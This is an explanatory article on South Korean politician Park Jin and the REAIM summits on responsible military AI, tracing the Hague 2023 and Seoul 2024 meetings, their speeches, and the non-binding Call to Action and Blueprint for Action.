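# Park Jin and the REAIM summits on responsible military AI

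## Who is Park Jin, and why did South Korea take up military AI?

Park Jin (born 1956) is a South Korean politician and former diplomat who served as foreign minister under President Yoon Suk Yeol from May 2022 to January 2024. During his term, South Korea and the Netherlands co-hosted the first international summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague on 15 and 16 February 2023. REAIM has since become a series of summits where governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups discuss how armed forces should use artificial intelligence. The summits produce statements of principle that are not legally binding. At the first summit, Park gave the closing remarks and announced that South Korea would host the second.

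The idea for the summit came from the Netherlands. South Korea joined later, through an agreement between the two countries' leaders that was mostly about other subjects, especially computer chips, so it is easy to overstate Park's own role.

### Park's career

Park passed the foreign service exam in 1977 but spent only a few months in the ministry before naval service and study abroad. He earned a master's degree at Harvard in 1985 and a doctorate in politics at Oxford in 1993. That year he entered politics as a press secretary to President Kim Young-sam and stayed on the presidential staff until 1998.

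In 2002 he won a by-election in Jongno, a district in central Seoul, and held the seat for ten years. From 2008 to 2010 he chaired the National Assembly's Foreign Affairs, Trade and Unification Committee. According to The Korea Times' *Who is Park Jin?* (2023), he helped pass the free trade agreement with the United States in that role and met Joe Biden, who then chaired the equivalent committee in the US Senate. After eight years out of parliament, he returned in 2020 for a district in Gangnam, in southern Seoul, and sat until 2024.

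Park specialised in trade and the American alliance, and little in his record relates to weapons or software. The nearest link is the 2022 presidential campaign, when Yoon recruited Park to chair his Global Vision Committee. A profile in the Asia Business Daily credits Park with designing Yoon's foreign and security policies and with shifting attention from North Korean denuclearisation towards practical matters such as economic security and digital transformation. Profiles of incoming ministers tend to be generous, but this one suggests that Park already saw technology as part of foreign policy when he took office.

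According to *Former Ministers*, the South Korean foreign ministry's official list, Park was minister from 12 May 2022 to 10 January 2024, and Cho Tae-yul took over two days later. Park had left the ministry eight months before the second summit opened in Seoul.

### What "military AI" covers

The Dutch organisers defined the subject broadly. In *About REAIM 2023*, the Government of the Netherlands described armed forces adopting AI to analyse data and help make decisions, and asked whether humans would stay in control and who would be responsible for a machine's mistake. *REAIM 2023*, a notice from NL AIC, a Dutch AI coalition that contributed to the event, focuses on military operations: the use of force, the analysis and decisions around it, and the whole life cycle of an AI system.

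One military AI program might search hours of drone footage and mark what look like military vehicles, another might rank possible courses of action for a commander, and a third might predict which helicopter parts will fail next month so that a maintenance unit can order them early. None of these programs fires a weapon, but the first two can affect who gets killed. If the software marks a bus as a troop carrier and a tired officer accepts the marking, a human has made the decision, but perhaps only formally.

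Governments were already discussing a narrower subject, lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), at the UN. These weapons select and attack targets without further human action. The talks take place in a group of governmental experts under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that bans or restricts particular kinds of arms. The drone-footage program falls outside that subject as long as a person decides whether to attack.

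The summit opened a second forum before the first had finished its work. Shortly afterwards, Alexander Hammelburg, a Dutch member of parliament, asked the foreign and defence ministers why they had not used the summit to get countries to commit politically to a ban on fully autonomous weapons. The ministers replied that they had chosen a broad and inclusive approach to push the subject up the political agenda and improve understanding of it, and so contribute in time to stronger regulation (Hammelburg, Hoekstra and Ollongren, 2023, *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer*).

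The ministers also acknowledged that the weapons talks had settled little. Countries had not agreed on how to define an autonomous weapon system or where to draw the line between full and partial autonomy. They also disagreed about the meaning of "meaningful human control", the phrase at the centre of the debate, and about whether a ban was needed. The ministers still wanted to keep negotiating under the existing convention, because all the major military powers belong to it and the ministers doubted that a treaty without those powers would work. They wanted to ban autonomous weapons that nobody could use in line with international law and to regulate the rest.

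The Dutch government intended REAIM to complement the UN weapons talks, not replace them. A wider forum could make progress on the many uses of AI that those talks leave out, and the ministers hoped it would help the talks too. The arrangement was also convenient, as Hammelburg had come close to pointing out, because a government could lead a large conference on military AI without asking anyone to give up a weapon.

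Wopke Hoekstra, the Dutch foreign minister, gave a simpler explanation at the summit for the decision to let in companies and researchers. Many of the ministers present, Hoekstra (2023) admitted in *Speech by Minister Hoekstra at the REAIM summit ministerial round table*, were "simply insufficiently familiar with the topic". They were laypeople, but they were also the ones making the deals. The programme reflected this, since its first theme was a basic explanation of what AI is and how it works. A discussion of testing and reliability also needed private firms, because they write much of the software that armed forces buy and do much of the testing.

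### How South Korea became co-host

Hoekstra announced the summit in September 2022 at the UN General Assembly in New York. The Government of the Netherlands' *The Netherlands to host international summit on artificial intelligence* (2022) stated the aim of setting an agenda that would ultimately lead to international agreements on developing and using the technology responsibly. The announcement already gave the dates, the venue and the kinds of participants, but the only partner it named was the Dutch defence ministry.

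Park met Hoekstra in Seoul on 28 September, a week later. *2022년도 업무 추진 성과* (2022), the South Korean foreign ministry's report on its results for the year, includes the meeting in a series of Dutch-Korean contacts that began in June, when Yoon met the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, on the margins of a NATO summit. The two foreign ministers discussed security and defence cooperation, but it is unclear whether either of them raised the REAIM summit.

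The firm commitment came on 17 November 2022, when Rutte visited Seoul. He and Yoon raised relations between their countries to a "strategic partnership", the first upgrade since 2016. Their joint statement, the Government of the Netherlands' *Gezamenlijke verklaring over de totstandkoming van een strategisch partnerschap* (2022), has nineteen paragraphs. The fifth is mainly about cyberspace, but it ends with their agreement to work together on responsible AI and to co-host REAIM the following February. Several later paragraphs cover semiconductors and supply chains, which led the news. The Korea Herald's report, carried on Daum, was headlined *South Korea, Netherlands agree to expand chip cooperation*.

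By January 2023 the arrangement was official. The Council of the European Union's *Presentation of the first Global Summit on Responsible Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a note from the Dutch delegation to other EU governments, listed Hoekstra as host and the Republic of Korea as co-host. The Dutch had chosen the summit's date, place and general purpose without South Korea, but South Korea could still influence who came, what they talked about and, as it turned out, whether there would be a second summit.

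The Government of the Netherlands' *Co-hosting the REAIM 2023 Summit*, a short Q&A from before the event, gives the Korean government's reasons. Armies were using AI in more and more settings, and Seoul saw a growing need to discuss this internationally. It wanted to create political momentum and encourage a "multistakeholder" approach, one that includes companies, academics and civil society alongside governments. It had run a similar large meeting before, the Seoul Conference on Cyberspace in 2013. South Korea, like the Netherlands, was also planning to use military AI itself, and had drawn up a Defense AI Strategy in response to what it called a rapidly changing security environment.

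The World Emerging Security Forum, a yearly conference that South Korea hosts on newer kinds of threat, is the government's best evidence that this interest was more than a favour to the Dutch. The second forum, held on 21 and 22 June 2022, three months before Hoekstra's announcement, brought together people from government, business, universities and civil society to discuss health, cyber threats and new technology. The Korean government had also been using the series for sessions on what AI means for international peace and security. The forum resembles a small REAIM, with the same mix of guests and no binding results. The series started in 2021 under the previous president, so neither Yoon nor Park can take credit for the original interest.

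### What Seoul hoped to gain

Park opened the June forum less than six weeks after taking office. According to the ministry's report, he promised that South Korea would act as a "global pivotal state" by raising awareness of new security threats and encouraging cooperation among the parties involved. He used the phrase again in August with the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and spoke of a state that contributes to freedom, peace and prosperity. It was the Yoon government's name for its main foreign policy ambition, to help shape international rules well beyond the Korean peninsula. The ministry's stated tasks under this heading included leading the discussion and making of international norms in major fields.

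In a ministry press release distributed by Public (2024), officials later described co-hosting the first REAIM summit as part of South Korea's efforts "as a Global Pivotal State" to establish norms for the responsible use of AI.

Yoon also used an overlapping slogan, a new "digital order", meaning a set of shared international principles for digital technology. He promoted it through what his government called the New York Initiative in September 2022 and the Paris Initiative in June 2023, according to the Korea Herald article *Seoul summit charts framework on responsible AI military use* (2024), carried on Daum. Park linked the order to military AI in The Hague, describing it as one "that promotes freedom, solidarity, and human rights" (*Closing Remarks by H.E. Park Jin*, 2023). Only the New York Initiative came before the agreement to co-host, so the Paris Initiative cannot have been a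 reason for it.

These slogans probably explain less than the ministry implied. "Global pivotal state" could describe nearly anything South Korea did abroad, and the ministry's 2022 report applies it to climate finance and vaccine donations. The same report lists only two extra staff for emerging-technology security and health security combined. The slogans do explain why Seoul would have welcomed a Dutch proposal. The government had promised to shape international rules and needed an area in which to do so, and countries had agreed on few rules for military AI.

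South Korea's position between the small states and the superpowers also helps explain its interest. In the joint statement, Yoon and Rutte called their countries "middle-powers", a term for states that lack a superpower's strength and seek influence by convening others and proposing rules. The Dutch ambassador in Seoul, Joanne Doornewaard, said in Kang (2023), *Foreign minister stresses need for responsible use of AI in military domain*, that REAIM showed how smaller and medium-sized countries could start international discussion of future challenges. South Korea cannot decide how the American or Chinese armed forces use AI, but as a host it can help choose the guests and the agenda, and take part in drafting before positions harden.

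Elsewhere in its 2022 report, the Korean ministry was open about what it hoped to gain from such work. It expected that getting Korean positions into international rules on seabed mining and civil aviation would help Korean firms explore for minerals and help the country's aviation industry grow. It wanted to steer new cybersecurity norms to serve the national interest. It also thought that chairing a conference of the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates international sales of conventional weapons, could raise South Korea's standing as a responsible arms exporter. The country had agreed weapons contracts worth 12.4 billion dollars with Poland that year. The ministry was also campaigning for a seat on the UN Security Council for 2024 and 2025, and saw visible work on the Council's concerns as a way to prepare for it.

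None of those passages is about military AI, and reading them as a secret plan for REAIM would go too far. But the same incentives apply to it fairly directly. A country that buys, builds and exports weapons has good reason to want a say in what "responsible" will mean, and it can also sincerely worry about the risks.

Park combined the summit in The Hague with ordinary economic business. On 17 February, the day after his closing remarks, he spoke at a roundtable on economic security, supply chains and Indo-Pacific strategy at the Clingendael Institute, a Dutch think tank. The Korean embassy had helped to organise it. According to the institute's *South Korea and the Netherlands* (2023), Park stressed that both countries are open trading nations with intertwined supply chains, especially in semiconductors. One panellist came from ASML, the Dutch company whose machines chipmakers need to produce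 the most advanced chips. ASML was then preparing a 240 billion won site in Hwaseong, South Korea. The panel urged governments to help businesses work together, and a Dutch trade mission to South Korea was due the next month. The discussion also touched on AI, though as "AI for public good".

The chip partnership probably made the summit easy to agree on, because officials were already meeting often and looking for things to do together. Military AI is unlikely to have been a pretext for selling chips, since the two governments could have traded semiconductors without a summit on the laws of war. The partnership continued to combine the two subjects after Yoon and Rutte had both left office. The Government of the Netherlands' *Joint statement between the Minister of Foreign Affairs and the Trade Minister* (2026), from a meeting of both countries' foreign and trade ministers in Seoul that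 February, lists responsible military AI among the partnership's areas of progress, between economic security and cybersecurity.

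## What did Park Jin say at the first summit in The Hague?

The summit drew about 2,000 people to The Hague on 15 and 16 February 2023. The first day had more than 40 sessions, and companies could show their products in what the Government of the Netherlands called a "Responsible Innovation Hub". Park and Hoekstra both said that participants came from more than 80 countries, but not all of them seem to have sent a delegation. AFP's *Dutch forum takes aim at 'worrying' AI uses in war* (2023) reported that 50 countries attended, including the United States and China. The organisers had not invited Russia, because of its invasion of Ukraine. Ukraine did not attend either, according to TechSpot.

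Park spoke at the closing ceremony on the second day. The ministry's text of his remarks is about 600 words long, and much of it is thanks and announcements. Several of his arguments are only a sentence or two long, so it is easy to read too much into them.

### The Terminator and the threat from North Korea

Park began by saying that artificial intelligence made him think of *Terminator*. He described Skynet, the dangerous AI system that the heroes must stop to save humanity, and called the story a cautionary tale about AI's "potential unintended consequences", which many participants had raised that day.

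Shim Sang-min of the Asan Institute, a Seoul think tank, made the same comparison a day later in a column calling for Korean leadership on military AI (심 (2023), in *인공지능(AI)의 군사적 이용 문제에서 한국의 리더십을 기대한다*). But Shim began with a more ordinary failure, in which biased data or a flawed algorithm leads a system to mistake civilians for combatants and fire on them. Shim asked who would answer for that, and from what stage humans needed to be in control. "Unintended consequences" covers both Skynet turning on its makers and people acting on a program's mistake, such as marking a bus as a troop carrier. The film draws attention to the first, which is less common.

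Park added that governments had to "prepare and act before it is too late" because AI was developing rapidly. He did not say what would make it too late, but he may have meant that rules are easier to agree on before armed forces have bought systems and built their plans around them. He proposed only further discussion: a session on AI at that year's World Emerging Security Forum, more political attention, and a second summit in South Korea. These proposals were mild given the urgency of his warning, although ministers who admitted to barely knowing the subject were perhaps not ready for much else.

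Park said that acting early mattered especially to South Korea, which faced "a real threat from North Korea" and its growing nuclear and missile programmes. He did not explain how this threat relates to rules for AI, and people can use it to argue for opposite conclusions about those rules.

Missile warning is a good example. A missile from North Korea can reach Seoul within minutes, so an officer has very little time to decide whether a radar track is an attack. Software that sorts the tracks faster would help, and a government with a hostile nuclear neighbour has good reason to want it. But if the software mistakes a test launch for an attack, there may be no time to catch the error before South Korea responds. That is a reason to test such software thoroughly and to keep it out of some decisions altogether.

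The threat is therefore a reason for both capability and restraint. North Korea would probably ignore any rules, but they could still prevent South Korean accidents. Park (2023) put more weight on strength in *Congratulatory Remarks by H.E. Park Jin*, a message to a Korean-American forum that September, in which he quoted the former US secretary of state John Foster Dulles as saying that "weakness invites aggression". The quotation concerned nuclear deterrence, but Park went on to list AI among the advanced sectors that had become part of the alliance. Shim thought that AI could let a country with weaker forces close the gap at once, which would appeal to any government that feels threatened.

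### Counting missiles and checking software

Park then argued that controlling military AI differs from earlier efforts at control, because AI "is primarily about invisible software, not visible hardware".

If two countries agree to keep no more than 100 missile launchers each, inspectors can count the launchers at each base, and satellites can look for new ones between visits. Building 20 extra launchers takes factories, crews and time, which leaves traces.

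Suppose they agree that their drones may use only software that reliably tells buses from troop carriers. The inspector can count the drones, but a drone looks the same whether its software is good or bad. So the inspector asks for the program and tests it on 1,000 pictures of buses, and it marks none of them as a troop carrier. The true error rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. If the drones film 10,000 buses in a month, they could wrongly mark up to about 30 of them. The result also holds only for pictures like those in the test, and snow or a new camera could change it. After the inspector leaves, the air force can install a different version of the software in an afternoon.

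Park was right that checking software is much harder than counting missiles. Jeon Woo-jeong, a legal scholar at the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST), later made the related point in *Nature Electronics* that armed forces would find it very hard to turn principles for military AI into technical measures (Asia Business Daily's *'Military AI Concerns' Professor Jeon Woo-jeong of KAIST, First Korean Legal Scholar*).

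But developing the largest AI models also takes advanced chips, data centres and a great deal of electricity, which governments can see and restrict. Park wrote in 2026 that such resources were becoming part of "a single strategic ecosystem", with export controls as a central issue of diplomacy. Restricting these resources helps control who can train a large model, but it helps much less with the drone, since a small chip may be enough to run a finished targeting program.

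Governments had also tried before to agree on rules for invisible software. In 2015 a group of UN experts settled on eleven voluntary norms for how states should behave in cyberspace. One is that a state should not use cyber operations to damage another country's critical infrastructure, such as its power grid, in breach of international law. The experts wrote rules about what states do with malicious programs rather than trying to count them, and governments could take the same approach to military AI. Lopez Conte (2026), in *From Cyberspace to AI*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, looks to cybersecurity for lessons on cooperation, accountability and building confidence between states. Park named South Korea's 2013 cyberspace conference as experience to build on, along with the Nuclear Security Summit it hosted in 2012, which dealt with visible material.

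But cyber norms have not stopped states from misusing software. North Korea still used stolen cryptocurrency to pay for its weapons programmes, a problem that participants discussed at the security forum Park opened in December 2023. Military AI may be even harder to police. Victims of a cyberattack can examine the infected machines, but people who survive an air strike on a bus cannot tell whether software chose the target or whether an officer checked it. Only the attacker's records would show that. The experience with cyber norms therefore weakens Park's claim that the problem was new, but supports his view that it was difficult.

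### Latecomers

Park also expected tension between countries that already have AI and those that do not. He argued that AI is so closely tied to daily life and the economy that there would be "natural reservations" about any control that stopped latecomers from developing their own.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is an obvious precedent, though Park did not mention it. It recognises five states as nuclear powers and commits its other members to do without nuclear weapons, which many of them have resented for decades. It would be harder to get countries to accept a similar bargain over AI, because the technology that finds vehicles in drone footage can also find tumours in scans.

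This objection works against limits on having AI but is much weaker against limits on using it. A rule that a person must approve every attack doesn't stop anyone from building a hospital system or a chatbot. A requirement for extensive testing falls in between, because the United States might be able to meet it while a small country with few engineers could not.

The Philippines, one of the countries with less AI, called for stronger international rules and human control over AI at the ministerial round table in The Hague, which Park attended, while also raising concerns about development (the Philippine Department of Foreign Affairs' *PH Calls for More Rules, Human Control at Military AI Summit* (2023)). It was only one government, but a country that expects to face other countries' military AI before it has much of its own has good reason to want controls.

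Park ended by saying that responsible military use is "not just a technical matter, but a political one". The bus example supports this, because engineers can estimate that a program might get 3 buses in 1,000 wrong, but they cannot determine by measurement whether an air force should accept that rate or who should be responsible for the errors. Park used the point mainly to ask for attention and commitment, and did not develop it.

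### What Park left out, and what Hoekstra added

Park wanted to prevent "wrong uses" of AI but did not say which uses he meant. He did not mention international humanitarian law, which limits how armed forces may fight and protects civilians, or say that humans should keep control over the use of force.

Hoekstra (2023), in *Speech by Minister Wopke Hoekstra at the REAIM Summit closing event*, went somewhat further. He wanted countries to develop and use military AI "within the parameters of international law". He worried about AI's potential to think and act for humans, and insisted that people must take responsibility at all times, including for decisions about life and death. But he did not name humanitarian law or explicitly ask for human control.

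The two ministers otherwise agreed on a good deal. Hoekstra also called AI as political as it is technical, and he argued for urgency more fully than Park did, comparing the speed of ChatGPT's development with governments' record of reaching agreements. He said the summit's work differed from traditional arms control because AI "is much more about risk management". Arms control usually limits what states may have, whereas risk management aims to prevent accidents and misuse of technology they will have anyway. Park's worry about latecomers points to a similar approach, since a government that expects resistance to limits on AI will probably look for something less restrictive.

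Park left out human control, even though the Philippines had raised it at a meeting he attended. But it would be unfair to make too much of his omissions, because the speech was short and he asked other countries to support the summit's Call to Action, which deals with both law and human responsibility.

### The Call to Action

The Government of the Netherlands' *REAIM Call to Action* (2023) has a preamble and 25 points. In the preamble, governments stressed that military use of AI should fully respect international legal obligations and not undermine security, stability and accountability. In point 3, they admitted that they could not fully anticipate how AI would affect military affairs.

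The most important promise is in point 6, where governments agreed to "work to ensure that humans remain responsible and accountable" for decisions made with AI. Point 12 calls for safeguards and human oversight, "bearing in mind human limitations due to constraints in time and capacities". For example, a commander who approves 200 targets from a computer in an eight-hour shift has less than two and a half minutes for each, and may have little real control over any of these decisions despite being fully accountable for all of them.

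Point 8 is relevant to the question Park left open about North Korea. Adopting AI too late may put a country at a military disadvantage, while adopting it too early, without enough research and testing, may cause unintended harm. The governments did not say how to balance these risks, but proposed exchanging lessons about reducing risk. Point 15 addresses the concern about latecomers through international exchange, so that all states, "especially developing countries", can benefit from AI and deal with its risks.

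Much of the rest is practical. Armed forces should train the people who use AI to understand its limits, including biased data. States should write national strategies, and companies should share good practice as far as national security and trade secrets allow. The main verbs are "invite", "encourage" and "support", and the document sets no deadlines and requires no reports. The words "weapon" and "humanitarian" do not appear in the text. Reuters' *US, China, other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial intelligence* called the document "modest", and human rights experts objected that it was not legally binding.

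Accounts differ on how many governments endorsed it. Hoekstra announced "more than 60 countries" from the stage, and Reuters gave the same figure, while Kang reported 60. A month later, *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* (2023), from GCSP, a security policy centre in Geneva, gave 57 states, including every permanent member of the UN Security Council except Russia. RSIS (2023), a school of international studies in Singapore, wrote "over 50", which is consistent with 57.

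Part of the gap may come from how people counted territories. The official list is titled *REAIM 2023 Endorsing Countries and Territories* (Government of the Netherlands, 2023), and some people would leave out a territory that is not a state. Rounding on the day could account for the rest. Some reports may also have confused attendance with endorsement. TechSpot, for example, reported that over 60 countries attended and that all of them except Israel had signed. Late signatures cannot explain the gap, because the lower numbers came later. The official page gives no total, so 57 is the safest figure for states.

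### The American declaration

On the same day as Park's speech, the United States presented a separate text in The Hague, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. Park welcomed it as an effort to promote "best practices". Bonnie Jenkins, the State Department's under secretary for arms control, spoke of an obligation to create strong norms while allowing for future changes in military uses of AI (Associated Press' *U.S. launches artificial intelligence military use initiative* (2023)).

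Like the Call to Action, the declaration is not legally binding, but it is more specific about law. The opening of the U.S. Department of State's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023) names international humanitarian law and places military AI within a "responsible human chain of command and control". The November 2023 version also covers rigorous testing, staff training, safeguards, and systems with clearly defined functions, according to *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy* (2023), an entry in the AGORA database of AI policies. An armed force could build these commitments into how it buys and approves software.

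The United States proposed the declaration, which gained supporters over the following year. Vice President Kamala Harris announced on 1 November 2023 that 32 states had endorsed it (the Lieber Institute's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023)). *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries* (Vergun, 2023) reported that the number reached 47 later that month. By March 2024, 54 states had endorsed it and there were ten agreed measures, and 161 people from 60 countries came to a first plenary meeting to plan working groups (Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024)).

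China endorsed the Call to Action but recommended working through the UN. It was unlikely to endorse the US-led declaration, but that text was more detailed, so Park had good reason to support both.

### Park's other statements on AI

During the rest of his term, Park mostly spoke of AI as one of several technologies that matter for security and trade. In another 2023 speech, at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, he said he wanted to extend cooperation with the United States to AI, biotechnology and quantum computing. He also described a new division in his ministry that would work on international norms for emerging technologies (Korea Daily's *Korea-U.S. cooperation key to overcoming ‘polycrisis’*).

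Park kept the promise he had made in The Hague about the World Emerging Security Forum, which met in Seoul on 5 December 2023 with about 1,500 participants. One session dealt with the responsible use of AI, including military uses. According to the South Korean Ministry of Foreign Affairs, Park's opening remarks were about stronger global cooperation against threats from new technology, such as disinformation and North Korea's exploitation of cryptocurrency.

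Since leaving office, Park has taught "science diplomacy" at KAIST and advised the law firm Kim & Chang, according to *Dr Jin Park*, a profile from St Antony's College, his Oxford college. The profile also says he served on the National Assembly's defence and science committees, so he had some familiarity with weapons and technology as well as trade. In a lecture at the University of the Philippines, he discussed AI as a field for cooperation, particularly in education (Concordia, *Former ROK foreign minister speaks on science diplomacy, Philippine-Korea relations*). In May 2026 he was due to give the keynote at the opening of KAIST's centre for science diplomacy, on strategy in the AI era (KAIST, *Launch of Center for Science Diplomacy*).

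Park's clearest later statement on AI risk is a September 2026 newspaper column, *Korea's science diplomacy in the age of technopolitics* (Park, 2026). He warned that the risk of "unintended or potentially deviant behavior" grows as "agentic" AI, which carries out tasks by itself, becomes more capable. He wrote that recent cases had shown this but named none. This warning is closer to the Terminator story than anything else he discussed in The Hague, and this time he did write about human control and oversight, which he feared might not keep pace with the technology. However, the danger he had in mind was cyberattacks, and he did not discuss who should decide to use force.

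In the column, Park also proposed that South Korea help latecomer countries in Asia, the Middle East and Africa with AI training, data centres and joint projects, partly to narrow the "global AI divide". He counted REAIM and the AI Seoul Summit, a separate meeting in May 2024, among South Korea's achievements, but he wanted "a sustained national strategy rather than a series of one-off events".

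## How did South Korea's offer to host become the Seoul summit?

In The Hague, Park offered in a single sentence to host the second REAIM summit "in Korea in cooperation with the Netherlands", without naming a city or a date. Kang reported that the summit would take place the following year.

Park presented South Korea as an experienced host of security talks, citing the 2012 Nuclear Security Summit, where leaders discussed how to keep nuclear material away from terrorists, and the 2013 Conference on Cyberspace. Both belonged to series with rotating hosts, and the Netherlands later hosted a meeting in each. Neither series led to a treaty. The examples showed that Seoul could run a large meeting and get governments to make voluntary commitments, which was roughly what a second REAIM summit would need.

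Park's promise to bring together governments, companies, civil society and academia repeated what his government had said before the first summit. The Dutch embassy in Seoul later gave other reasons why South Korea was a suitable host. The country makes advanced memory chips for AI, has its own generative AI models, and produces weapons and other defence equipment that use AI (Netherlands and You's *Towards responsible AI in military domain* (2024)).

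### Setting the place and date

The offer was still vague ten months later, when Yoon made a state visit to the Netherlands on 12 and 13 December 2023. He and Rutte committed their countries to "co-hosting the REAIM Summit 2024". The Government of the Netherlands' *Joint statement between the government of the Republic of Korea* (2023) has 20 points, many of them about chips, energy and trade, and only one sentence on the summit, with no city or dates. But the two leaders had now made the promise themselves, so it no longer depended on who was foreign minister.

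The South Korean Ministry of Foreign Affairs' press release *REAIM Regional Consultations (ASIA) Held on February 26-27*, dated 29 February 2024, appears to be the first official notice that the summit would be held in Seoul on 9 and 10 September. Park had left office seven weeks earlier. Officials may have settled the city and dates while he was still minister, but it is unclear who chose them.

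### From Park to Cho

Yoon named Cho Tae-yul as the next foreign minister on 19 December, six days after the state visit ended. The change seems to have been unrelated to military AI. Park was reportedly considering running in the April 2024 parliamentary election (Kim 2023, *Yoon names new intelligence chief, foreign minister in latest Cabinet shakeup*), and other cabinet members were leaving to run too. *Impact Player*, a profile of Cho by the Washington think tank CSIS, also linked the change to Park's return to electoral politics.

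Cho was a career diplomat who had joined the ministry in 1979. He had been ambassador to the UN in Geneva and New York, and chaired a dispute panel at the World Trade Organization. Park had better political connections, but Cho probably knew more about getting many governments to agree on a text.

In his inauguration speech as foreign minister, Cho Tae-yul thanked Park for completing the framework of the "global pivotal state" policy and promised "tangible achievements" under it (Cho, 2024). He did not mention REAIM or military AI, but he expected a bigger role for the ministry's new International Technology Rules and Cooperation Division, probably the one Park had described in Washington. On 4 April, Cho met the Dutch foreign minister, Hanke Bruins Slot, in Brussels, and they agreed to work closely on the summit, according to the South Korean Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2024).

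Ambassador Lee Won Ik led the preparatory team. On 3 June, with 100 days to go, Lee called in officials from the defence ministry, the armed services, the state weapons research agency and the data protection commission, among others. The foreign and defence ministries organised the summit jointly. In *Achievements and Challenges of the REAIM High-Level Summit*, Song praised the two ministries for giving a single message on a sensitive subject. Song teaches at South Korea's national diplomatic academy, so the praise does not come from an outsider.

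The defence ministry had scheduled two other international meetings for the same week, including one for defence ministers on 10 September. This gave ministers another reason to travel to Seoul.

### The regional consultations

South Korea and the Netherlands held five regional consultations before the summit, four of them with local co-hosts.

| Region | Place | Dates in 2024 | Local co-hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
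| Asia | Singapore | 26–27 February | Singapore |
| South-east Europe, the Middle East, the South Caucasus and Central Asia | Istanbul | 22–23 May | Türkiye |
| Europe and North America | Online | 30 May | None |
| Africa | Nairobi | 5–6 June | Kenya |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Santiago | 13–14 June | Chile and Costa Rica |

The fullest account is in *The Global Kaleidoscope of Military AI Governance* (2024) by Yasmin Afina, a researcher at the UN's disarmament research institute who attended all five. The Dutch and South Korean governments help fund the institute's technology programme, so Afina had some reason to write favourably about the organisers, but she also describes where governments disagreed.

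The four in-person meetings began with a day of forecasting exercises run by the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a Geneva organisation. In one, participants considered what happens when a country buys an AI surveillance and reconnaissance system from abroad. In another, they looked at military decisions made under high tension with little time.

The first exercise gives a practical example of Park's worry about latecomers. A country that buys software for analyzing drone footage from a foreign company may not know which pictures the company used to train it. If most of them showed European roads, the software may perform poorly on minibuses in Nairobi, and the buyer may have too few engineers to find this out in advance.

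Officials then compared national positions. The organisers asked about each region's main challenges, how humanitarian law should apply and what should come next. In Santiago, the discussion also covered policing, border security and organised crime, which are more pressing than war for many governments in the region.

Afina found six areas of broad agreement, including compliance with international law, the human role in accountability, and help for countries with less expertise. She also found five areas of disagreement, including which risks to put first, what resources countries have, and the "desired endgame". The disagreement over the endgame is large, and may help explain why governments in Seoul promised more discussion of future rules without saying what form the rules should take.

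China, India and Pakistan took part in the Singapore meeting. China was therefore involved in the preparations from the first consultation, more than six months before it declined to support the result.

### Three more co-hosts

Singapore and Kenya, which had each hosted a consultation, also co-hosted the summit. The South Korean Ministry of Foreign Affairs had listed Singapore as a co-host by June. On 1 August, when Lee's team briefed diplomats from about 90 countries, the ministry named only South Korea, the Netherlands and Singapore (South Korean Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Briefing Held for Diplomatic Corps in Korea* (2024)). Kenya and the United Kingdom had joined the list by 6 September, when GCSP published *Putting the Second REAIM Summit into Context* (2024).

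The wider group was meant to keep any single country or organisation from dominating the discussion, according to Lee in the Reuters report *Sixty countries endorse ‘blueprint’ for AI use in military; China opts out*. It included an African co-host, Kenya, and a nuclear-armed one, the United Kingdom. But the ministry had published the three main topics by 1 August, so the two countries can have had little influence over the agenda unless they were involved before they were publicly named.

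### The summit in Seoul

The summit drew 1,952 participants from 96 countries, including 38 officials of ministerial rank, according to the Korea Herald's report on Daum. It was about the same size as the first. The organisers again did not invite Russia.

Defence officials, whose ministries buy and use military AI, were more prominent in Seoul than in The Hague, where two foreign ministers, Park and Hoekstra, had closed the event. Defence ministers led the Dutch, Singaporean and Kenyan delegations, and a senior defence official led the British one (South Korean Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024 Opening Session* (2024)).

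The programme had three themes: the effects of AI on international peace and security, how to apply it responsibly, and how to govern it in future. Each had a main panel, and there were 47 smaller sessions. The first day's speakers included the head of South Korea's air force, researchers, and Mike Baylor, the chief digital and AI officer of the American arms company Lockheed Martin. Baylor wanted manufacturers, policymakers and users to develop guardrails together and warned that regulation was struggling to keep up (The Korea Times' *Global summit in Seoul calls for guardrails for military use of AI* (2024)).

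In one special session, experts explained what policymakers need to know about AI, and in another, technical specialists discussed how to build policies into actual systems. Korean companies also showed their military AI in the hotel lobby, where they could promote "their products and technologies to visitors from around the world", according to the South Korean Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024).

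On the second day, Cho chaired a round table with representatives of more than 90 states. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, warned about losing human judgement and control, but added that not deploying an AI system "can also come at high costs" for armed forces. Cho then presented the Blueprint for Action at the closing session.

### The Blueprint for Action

The Blueprint is not legally binding. Governments endorsed it, but its 20 points also invite companies, researchers and civil society to act. The published text (REAIM, 2024) is divided into three areas that match the summit's themes.

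The first area, points 1 to 6, covers peace and security. In point 2, governments recognise that AI may make attacks more precise, help protect civilians and support peacekeeping. In point 4, they list uses that may need particular attention, including AI-enabled weapons, cyber operations and "decision-support systems for combat operations". The program that marks vehicles in drone footage is one such system, so it is on the same list as weapons. Point 5 covers weapons of mass destruction and includes the sentence on nuclear weapons that reportedly put China off.

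Points 7 to 12 cover putting responsible AI into practice. Under point 9, responsibility "can never be transferred to machines", so an officer who approves an attack on a wrongly labelled bus cannot blame the software. Under the same point, staff should be able to understand, explain and trace what a system produces. For the drone program, this could mean showing the officer which parts of the image led to the label "troop carrier", and recording who saw what so that investigators can check later.

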